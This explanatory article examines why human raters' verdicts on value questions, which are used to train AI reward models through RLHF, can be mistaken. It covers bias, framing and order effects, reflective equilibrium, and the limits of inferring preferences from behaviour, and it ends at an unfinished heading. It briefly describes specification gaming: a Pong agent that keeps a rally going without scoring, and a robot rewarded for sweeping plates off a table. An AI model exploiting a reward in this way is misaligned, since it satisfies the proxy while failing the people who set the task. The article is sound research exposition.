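# Why people's direct answers to value questions can be wrong

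## What is a direct answer to a value question, and why train an AI on it?

A value question is a question about which action or outcome is better, or about what someone should do. Examples are "Should I tell my friend that her business plan won't work?" and "Which of these two replies to an angry customer is better?" A direct answer is the verdict a person gives when asked, without arguments, expert help or long reflection. AI developers collect large numbers of these verdicts from people called raters and train their systems on them, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

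One plan for building an AI system that reliably does what people want is to ask people a large number of questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and then optimise the system to do well according to that model. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell described this plan in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written when both worked at OpenAI. If people answered every question correctly, only the machine learning could go wrong. Irving and Askell gave four reasons to think that people will answer some questions incorrectly.

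### Why developers ask instead of writing rules

The alternative is to write down what the machine should do, but this fails even for household chores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule has to refer to the robot's sensors, so somebody must define a clean table in terms of camera images. A simple rule such as "no objects visible on the table" would reward a robot that sweeps the plates onto the floor.

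Values are harder still. By "human values" Irving and Askell mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness or loyalty. One difficulty is that rules about values refer to facts that a machine must recognise. A rule that mentions gender, for example, works only if the machine can recognise gender. Irving and Askell cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial gender classifiers had an error rate of 1% on white men and up to 34% on black women. People also judge many cases correctly without being able to state the rule they used. Values also differ between cultures, legal systems and situations, though Irving and Askell admit that this is as much a problem for a learned model as for a written list.

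The argument predates 2019. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) drew on a survey of the psychology literature to claim that people cannot accurately write down their own values, partly because their quick, intuitive valuations conflict with their slow, deliberate ones. On this view, statistical learning might do better, but learning human values well requires powerful AI, which cannot be built ethically without knowledge of human values.

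People can often judge a particular case even when they can't state the rule they are applying. For example, many people could pick which of two jokes is better suited to a funeral, though few could write down when such a joke is welcome. Irving and Askell therefore considered asking people many questions about particular actions and outcomes, then training a model on their answers. If the training works, the model should judge particular situations as people do, with the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules".

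### From a choice to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard recipe for a language model.

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from a huge body of text to continue any passage, and train it on questions paired with good answers until it replies to questions instead of rambling on.
2. Raters look at pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score.
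3. The language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

A system in training may produce far more behaviour than people could watch, so a reward model learns from a small number of human judgements and scores the rest. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. A rater could prefer one clip, call them equal, or say they were impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out. Contractors had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds over the average pair. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, without a written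 definition of a backflip, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people's comparisons were more consistent. Two raters may prefer the same clip even if one would give it six out of ten and the other nine. For the learning algorithm, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the simulated robots, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

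Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function on the right-hand side turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Under the model, then, about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the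 other.

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 in 100 chance as scores of 2 and 1, so a single score does not measure how good an output is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, makes this point by calling a reward model a proxy and not "an absolute measurement device".

Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the scores from the raters' choices. The algorithm adjusts the scores until the observed choices are as probable as possible. If three in four raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With millions of different outputs, the reward model cannot treat each pair separately. It has to find features of the outputs that account for the choices, which lets it score outputs no rater has seen.

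Raters have to keep judging outputs during training, because the outputs change as the system learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their system for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### How far developers still rely on comparisons

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", the stage that follows the initial learning from text. Much of the recent growth in post-training has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, such as a sum or a piece of code. Developers also use AI models to judge some outputs. But a value question has no answer key for a program to check against, and an AI judge needs a source for the standard it applies.

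At least one leading developer still uses human comparisons of outputs, but companies disclose little about how much these contribute to training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the company engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but gives no figures in that passage. It also describes post-training as aimed at the values in a written constitution, so human choices are not the only source of guidance. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, lists synthetic data, user interactions and material that the company and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals. It does not mention comparisons of outputs, but its categories are broad and may or may not include them.

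### Facts and values in one answer

The answer to "Would it be better for me to give up smoking or to carry on?" depends on facts, such as what smoking does to the lungs and how hard it is to stop, and on how much the person cares about pleasure now compared with health later. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) considers someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it has negligible effects on his health. He says "carry on". Another smoker knows the risks in detail, accepts them, and also says "carry on". The two answers are identical as training data, although learning the risks would change the first man's answer. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help him to smoke.

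Irving and Askell build this mixture of facts and values into their plan. For a system that learns to make statements, the "better" ones would include "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain". If a rater approves all three, the data records each approval in the same form. This is convenient because nobody has to separate facts from values first, but it also means that the data doesn't distinguish a rater's factual mistakes from their values.

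### Ground truth and the two kinds of error

Ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. When the task is recognising cats in photographs, someone can check a disputed label by looking at the animal. With value questions, the raters' verdicts usually have to serve as the ground truth. When they do, a result such as predicting 95% of held-out verdicts shows that a reward model can predict raters, but it doesn't show whether the raters were right.

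Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that this practice assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. How well the last assumption holds depends on the kind of mistake raters make.

Random errors, such as misreading a reply or clicking the wrong button, point in no particular direction and cancel out over many answers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is a coin flip. If reply A is plainly better and every attentive rater picks it, about 95 in 100 raters will still choose A under this assumption, and A will still get the higher score. More raters make the result more reliable, which is one reason Irving and Askell thought aligning a very capable system might take thousands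 to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions.

Systematic errors go in the same direction across people or occasions, so averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose B is the worse reply but sounds more confident, and 60 out of 100 raters choose it for that reason. The score gap that best fits those choices is about 0.4 in favour of B. Ten thousand raters with the same bias would give a more precise estimate of the same gap.

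Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes that Irving and Askell mention, shows how much a majority's accuracy depends on whether each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

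So a developer with unreliable raters needs to know whether their errors are random, as well as how often they err. Ghafouri and colleagues think that disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand what they are judging in the same way, have stable views about it, and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many everyday RLHF tasks, where one reply is clearly better written or more accurate, plausibly meet these conditions, but contested moral questions are much less likely to.

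### Irving and Askell's four reasons

Irving and Askell list four reasons why a direct answer may be wrong:

1. People are biased. They favour members of their own group, for instance, and a direct answer tends to reflect fast, heuristic judgement more than slow deliberation.
2. They may not know the field. Whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice can depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions call for more kinds of expertise than any one person has.
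3. Some questions take more thinking than a person can do, especially in a short time. Chess and Go are the artificial examples; designing the best transit system for a city is the realistic one.
4. The correct answer may depend on the community concerned. In a trust game an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the right thing may be to return at least half, and a researcher could find this out by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. Elsewhere the answer may differ.

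Bias, ignorance and limited thinking power are shortcomings of the person answering. But when the right answer depends on the community, even a careful and well-informed rater can give an answer that is right for her own town and wrong for the next. In all four cases, Irving and Askell still believe a right answer exists, roughly the one a person would reach with full information and reflection. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

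Irving and Askell did not measure how often any of this happens. They called for experiments, and OpenAI said in the accompanying announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), that it planned to hire social scientists to run them. The studies would use only people, with volunteers standing in for AI systems, which were then too weak to hold the conversations in question. Irving and Askell had tried a few informal rounds among colleagues, in which two experts argued for opposite answers before a lay judge. They printed one transcript but warned readers not to take it as real data.

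## What would make such an answer wrong?

To call an answer wrong, we have to compare it with something. There is no equivalent of arithmetic for checking whether a woman should tell her friend that the business plan won't work. We could compare her answer with her other answers, with an expert's answer, or with the answer she would give if she knew everything relevant, had unlimited time and had no biases. Irving and Askell chose the idealised answer. The simpler comparisons are worth trying first because they catch some errors with much less effort.

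### Comparing a person's answers with each other

People disagree about which moral claims are true, so it helps to have a test that works without knowing the truth. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses inconsistency as such a test. If somebody believes a claim and also believes its denial, at least one of the two beliefs is wrong. The test also applies to answers a person would have given if the question had been presented differently. Suppose someone thinks it wrong to divert a runaway trolley towards one worker to spare five others. She should think the same if she hears the story in a Scottish accent, or if the storyteller talks of saving the five instead of killing the one, because neither change has any bearing on whether diverting the trolley is wrong. If the new wording would have reversed her verdict, she is wrong under one of the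 two wordings.

Experimenters often give each version of a question to a different group and estimate from the difference how many people would have switched. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Haidt and Baron, participants judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Some participants considered the lie told to a stranger, then to an acquaintance, then to a friend, while others considered the same buyers in reverse order. Of the participants who began with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend. Demaree-Cotton reads the gap as a 22% chance that a participant picked at random would have answered differently in the other order. That figure is a minimum, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out in the comparison.

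Suppose 100 people take part and half of them get each order. The 22 who would switch are right in one order and wrong in the other, so about 11 of them answer wrongly, whichever verdict is correct. The other 78 would give the same answer in both orders, but they can be wrong too. In total, about 23 of the 100 people answer wrongly if the lie to the friend really is worse, and about 77 do if the two lies are equally bad. The inconsistency shows that there are at least 11 errors, but not whether the total is 23 or 77.

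A conflict between two answers also doesn't show which one to discard. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had just been given a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it. Students who had to choose between a mug and a sum of money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could go home with exactly the same things, so the difference is hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

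This test doesn't detect a prejudice that a person applies evenly. An employer who always prefers applicants of his own religion, however the question is worded, is consistent.

### Comparing them with an expert's

An expert's answer is a good standard when everybody agrees on the goal and the hard part is working out the facts. Energy suppliers in some countries sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues, who are sceptical of most talk about mistaken preferences, accept that it is reasonable to call this a mistake. Customers want to pay less for the same electricity, and anyone with a calculator can rank the tariffs by price.

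Expertise of this kind covers only part of a typical value question. A doctor can tell a smoker what smoking is likely to do to him, but she has no special knowledge of how much he should care about pleasure now compared with health later. Moral philosophers may not be experts on that part either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of the cases swayed professional philosophers too, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Philosophers may still be better at other things, such as spotting a bad argument, but a developer can't assume that their verdicts are free of the errors she wants to remove.

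People usually trust experts because experts know more and have thought about the matter for longer. By that reasoning, someone who knew still more and had thought for still longer would be a better standard than any living expert.

### The answer after full information and reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines the right answer as the one a person would give if somebody pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, she had access to all the knowledge in the world, and she could think for as long as she liked. This definition fits the way people ordinarily talk about mistakes. A man who smokes because he believes smoking is harmless is mistaken, since he would answer differently if he knew the risks. The definition also leaves him in charge of his own values, because the standard is his own better-informed answer, not a doctor's.

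Economists have a very similar idea. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue that planners should "nudge" people towards better choices, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for trying to work out what people would choose without such flaws. So the arguments for and against purified preferences in economics apply to the AI proposal with little change.

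Bias, ignorance and limited thinking power, three of Irving and Askell's reasons for doubting direct answers, fit this standard well because we can imagine removing them. Nobody will ever have unlimited time, but we understand what having more would mean, and more time should bring a person closer to the right answer.

Answers can also differ without any mistake by the rater, because the right answer can depend on the community. A rater who has found out how much each town thinks a trustee should give back can correctly answer "half" for one town and "a third" for another. If the training data records only the question and not the community, the question has no single correct answer.

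Irving and Askell accept a separate complication, that people and cultures will still disagree about some cases even after ideal reflection. Two fully informed people would then give different verdicts on the same case in the same place.

### Reflective equilibrium in Rawls

Irving and Askell call their idealised answer "reflective equilibrium", a term from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's method starts from considered judgements, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not upset or frightened, and has nothing to gain or lose. She then looks for principles that account for these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and continues until none conflict.

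Suppose a woman judges that she should tell her friend about a flaw in his business plan. She tries out the principle that people should tell friends the truth about their plans. Then she thinks of another friend, who has already signed a lease and can't get out of it, and she feels that she would say nothing. She could narrow the principle to truths a friend can still act on. Or she could keep the principle and decide that her silence would be cowardice. Rawls doesn't require her to favour either the principle or her judgment about the second friend.

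The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow version of reflective equilibrium, which tidies up a person's initial judgements, from the wide version Rawls endorsed. In the wide version, the person considers every principle that might plausibly fit those judgements, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant theories, including those from psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever reach this state.

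In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage described a small case of such revision, which Infante and colleagues retell. His example involves four gambles whose prizes depend on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

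Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. Savage did too when he first saw the problem, which was then laid out differently, even though his theory of rational choice rules out this combination. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 have the same payoffs in both gambles of each pair, and for the first eleven tickets the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Savage kept the theory and gave up the combination, though he admitted that he still found it attractive.

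The AI proposal keeps Rawls's term but changes much of its meaning. Rawls describes work that a person does herself, on both principles and cases. Irving and Askell describe an end state that no rater will reach, so somebody else has to estimate it, and their definition doesn't mention principles. They also want biases removed before the person answers, so somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Rawls excludes judgements that people make in bad conditions, but most defenders of his method refuse to exclude judgements because of their content, since people are supposed to decide which beliefs to keep through the reflection itself.

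The biggest change is in how the result is used. Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths, and he set aside the question of whether each person has only one equilibrium. A philosopher can leave that question open, but a developer who treats the equilibrium as ground truth needs an answer, because two equilibria would give the same question two incompatible labels.

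### Is there a rational chooser inside the fallible one?

Infante and colleagues argue that the idealised answer may not exist. They use Thaler and Sunstein's favourite example, a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. One customer, Joe, takes cream cake when it is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. They ask whether he would choose the same dish regardless of which was at the front.

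SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. To choose, he needs a rate of exchange between health and enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that reasoning must supply one. If reasoning doesn't, he still feels the same pull as Joe towards the dish at the front and can give in to it without breaking any rule of reasoning. If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be odd to call that Joe's real preference.

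Infante and colleagues think the idea of purified preferences rests on bad psychology. They say people who use the idea imagine an "inner rational agent", a perfectly coherent chooser trapped in a shell of poor memory, weak will and wandering attention. Removing the shell is supposed to reveal the agent's true preferences. Identifying this agent with slow, deliberate thinking doesn't help, because such thinking probably evolved to aid older, faster processes, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself. Irving and Askell quote Sugden's objection and accept that moral judgement comes from a messy combination of many brain areas, so they knew about the problem when they proposed the standard.

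In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered Hausman's reply to the critique and acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman thinks that satisfying a person's preferences is usually good evidence that her life is going well, but that the two aren't the same.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* answers the objection more directly by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would fit together for Joe without believing that there is a reasoner inside him. This answers the charge of bad psychology well, but it doesn't settle the cafeteria case, because "always cake" and "always fruit" are equally coherent.

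It may be better to accept that the standard has gaps. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed respecting a person's choice between two things wherever irrelevant circumstances don't change it, and accepting ambiguity elsewhere. Joe may have no settled preference between cake and fruit but still clearly prefer either to an empty plate. Then the idealised answer exists for some pairs and not for others. A rater who has to pick one option from every pair will label both kinds, and the labels will look the same in the data.

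### Could reflection end in more than one place?

A person who reaches a settled view on every question might still have reached different views by another route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main objections to reflective equilibrium, and Rawls allowed that a person's starting judgements, or the course of her reflection, may affect the view she reaches.

Suppose a man is deciding how much of his income to give to strangers. In one version of his life, he nurses his dying father at twenty and reads the arguments for giving at fifty. In another, he reads the arguments first. By sixty, he has had the same experiences and heard the same arguments in both versions, but he may weigh family against strangers quite differently. More information won't necessarily resolve the difference, because the two versions of him may agree on every fact.

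It is hard to fix this by specifying the best way to reflect, because a rule such as "reflect calmly", "imagine the people affected" or "prefer simple principles" favours some values over others, and somebody has to choose it. If the man chooses it using his present opinions, those opinions may be mistaken, and idealising was meant to correct such mistakes. If he has to choose it using his idealised opinions, the definition is circular, because nobody can say what those opinions are until the rule is chosen.

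One reply is that sensible routes of reflection may converge. That is a hope, and it is hard to test because nobody can run a person's reflection to its end even once. A stronger reply is that the routes don't have to agree on everything. The two versions of the man may differ over family and strangers while both reject cruelty for fun, so the standard gives a definite answer about such cruelty. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to the point where two lines of reflection parted and asking which took the better step. If neither made a mistake, he is content to call both views justified.

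A developer would then have a range of acceptable answers instead of one. Irving and Askell partly accept this. They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans. When an AI system recognises a disagreement, they want it to choose an action that is reasonable on either view or wait while people deliberate. They admit that waiting isn't always possible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right.

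### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the error

Even if every person had exactly one idealised answer, a developer would still have to infer it from what that person says and does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions.

They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, and stands for what she wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all her rationality, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the result, her policy $\pi$, which specifies what she does in each situation:

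$$\pi = p(R)$$

The task is to recover $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$. Take a woman who always picks fruit over cake. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of fruit | Value of cake | How she chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers fruit, no bias | +1 | −1 | takes what she values most | fruit |
| Prefers cake, with a bias | −1 | +1 | takes what she values least | fruit |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | takes fruit regardless of value | fruit |

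The second explanation sounds absurd only because people already believe that nobody regularly picks what they like least. That belief doesn't come from the woman's choices, which fit all three rows equally well.

A milder version of the same problem is quite realistic. Take again the case in which 60 out of 100 raters choose the more confident of two replies, but leave open which reply is better. Let $v$ be the difference in how much they value the replies, and $b$ the extra push that the confident tone gives. Adding $b$ to the Bradley–Terry formula gives

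$$P(\text{confident reply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v+b)}}$$

If $v = 0.4$ and $b = 0$, the probability that raters choose the confident reply is about 0.60. They do prefer that reply, so a reward model trained on their choices correctly scores it higher. If $v = -0.4$ and $b = 0.8$, the probability is the same, but the raters prefer the other reply and the tone has misled them. Their choices determine only the sum of $v$ and $b$, and adding raters doesn't show how much comes from each.

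If an experimenter rewrote the reply in a neutral tone, asked again, and got different choices, she would know that the tone had influenced people's choices but not that it had misled them. Tone may be part of what people value. When raters choose a joke for a funeral, for example, tone is much of what they should be judging.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this escape fails in general, even if the observer knows the person's whole policy and can predict every choice in every situation. The observer can still reverse all the values and the planner together without changing any prediction, because the two reversals cancel out. Guessing wrong can lead to a much worse result. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with all the person's behaviour would make the result fall short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

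Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They proved that reversing both parts of an explanation adds only a few symbols in any programming language that can express these operations briefly, so the true preference and its exact opposite come out about equally simple. A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include many details about her biases, such as why an irrelevant number sways her more when she buys chocolate than when she buys wine. This second claim is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments.

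Asking people which of their choices were errors doesn't get around the result, because their replies are themselves behaviour that has to be interpreted. The replies also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of choices like Savage's in which participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to make such judgments.

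A proposal by the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, which Infante and colleagues discuss, relies on such an assumption. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The economists would fit the answers with a model that allows for two known tendencies, distorting probabilities and giving losses more weight than gains. They would then set both tendencies to zero and choose the treatment that the corrected model favours. This is right only if the extra weight the patient gave to losses was an error. A physician who thought it was part of what the patient cared about would leave it in, and might choose a different treatment using the same survey.

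Some normative assumptions are easy to accept. Hardly anyone believes that an accent changes the ethics of diverting a trolley, or that customers want to pay more for the same electricity. People disagree much more about whether grief, family loyalty or fear of loss distorts a person's judgement or expresses what she values.

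## How far do wording, order and prejudice change moral judgements?

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists bias first among four reasons why people's direct answers to value questions can be wrong. Psychologists test for bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a question's wording or the name on a job application, and seeing whether the answers change.

### The disease problem

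A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because the description has changed. In the best-known example, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths.

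| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both groups faced the same options, because if 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die. The method that Demaree-Cotton applied to the lie about the car implies that at least half the people would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording.

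A developer who saw only one group's choices would think people had a clear preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the certain programme's score is about 0.9 higher than the risky one's based on the first group's choices, but about 1.3 lower based on the second group's.

In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem and 12 other psychological experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Wording still changed people's choices in the disease problem, though the effect was about half its original size.

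The reversal is less alarming than it looks because both programmes save 200 lives on average. Somebody who cares only about the average number of survivors has no reason to prefer either, so if she has to pick one, the wording may break the tie.

### The average effect of wording

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined the results of 109 articles, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral choice in terms of good outcomes, such as lives saved, or bad ones, such as lives lost. To compare experiments that used different scales, they converted the results to a measure called Cohen's $d$:

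$$d = \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was half a standard deviation ($d = 0.50$), which psychologists usually call medium-sized. The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary between people. The effect was about the same for students and non-students, and for online and laboratory experiments.

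This average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. The small studies in the collection had suspiciously large effects, and many results were only just statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to stand in for unpublished studies and got a corrected effect of $d = 0.22$. The correction assumes that the small studies had larger effects because those with weaker results went unpublished, so 0.22 is a rough estimate.

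If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, $d = 0.22$ means that about 59% of one group lies above the other group's average. With no effect the figure would be 50%, and with $d = 0.50$ it would be about 69%. On a yes-or-no question that divides people almost evenly, an effect of 0.22 would correspond to about 54% answering "yes" under one wording and 46% under the other. An effect of 0.50 would correspond to about 60% and 40%.

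More than four-fifths of the effects in the collection come from the disease problem or variations on it, such as versions with a different disaster or number of lives. The average is therefore much better evidence about choices between certain and risky rescues than about judgements of lying, loyalty or fairness.

### Testing professional philosophers

Moral philosophers spend years comparing cases and asking which differences matter, so they might be harder to sway. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with trolley cases. In Switch, the case from the previous section, a person can flip a switch to divert the trolley from five people to one. In Push, the person can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the trolley's path.

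Most people condemn pushing the man, whichever case they read first. They tend to approve of flipping the switch if they read Switch first, but to condemn it if they read Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of the cases affected philosophers, other academics and non-academics to a similar degree. In one set of cases from the study, according to Demaree-Cotton, 70% of participants rated the two kinds of killing as equally good or bad if they read the Push type first, compared with 54% if they read the Switch type first.

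The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reported that 62% of the philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases pushed opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. He thought some philosophers had let the order sway their verdicts and then chosen a principle to justify them.

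If the order of two stories changes how a person judges them, that is a problem for reflective equilibrium. Her judgement could shape one of her principles, and that principle could lead her to misjudge other cases.

For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two trolley cases and two problems modelled on the disease problem. Half were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were described differently, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants.

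The philosophers did no better than the other academics:

- When the first problem spoke of people who would "die", 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme. When it spoke of people who would be "saved", 32% did. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.
- Among all participants, 45% gave Push and Switch the same rating if Push came first, and 24% did if Switch came first.
- Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very cases, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected by order.

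Participants told to reflect were less likely to give both trolley cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54% of the others), but the order of the cases biased both groups about equally.

This is good evidence against an easy remedy, but weaker evidence about ideal reflection. A minute and a half is a short time to think about a moral dilemma. Irving and Askell also imagine somebody pointing out a person's biases to her, and nobody told these participants that order was likely to sway them. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2012 that he didn't know whether such a warning would reduce the effect or increase it by making people keener to be consistent.

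The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the wording effect isn't a bias. If participants take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400", it makes sense to choose the certain programme in the first case and the risky one in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Experts on framing should know that the numbers are meant to be exact, but the effect was no smaller among them. The wording also had less influence on a problem when participants read it second rather than first, although the sentences were the same.

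The finding about principles did not recur in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. But only 66 of them both took the version closest to the original experiment and didn't know about the earlier research, which is too few to show that the 2012 result was a fluke. So far, there is strong evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts but only weak evidence that it changes their principles.

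In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. They had published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The disease problem again produced the largest effect, and was the only one of the five that clearly swayed the philosophers. Another scenario asked whether a man should make a noise to lure a shark away from five swimmers, knowing that it would kill a fisherman on the way. Laypeople were more willing to agree when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, but the wording had no clear effect on philosophers. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the philosophers' apparent advantage here would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for having tested several scenarios.

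Order changes some judgements more than others. Alex Wiegmann, Yasmina Okan and Jonas Nagel argued in *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) that it affects only judgements of actions people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable action comes immediately before. The 2015 study mostly fits this. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while that of Push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2.

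### Does framing change enough judgements to matter?

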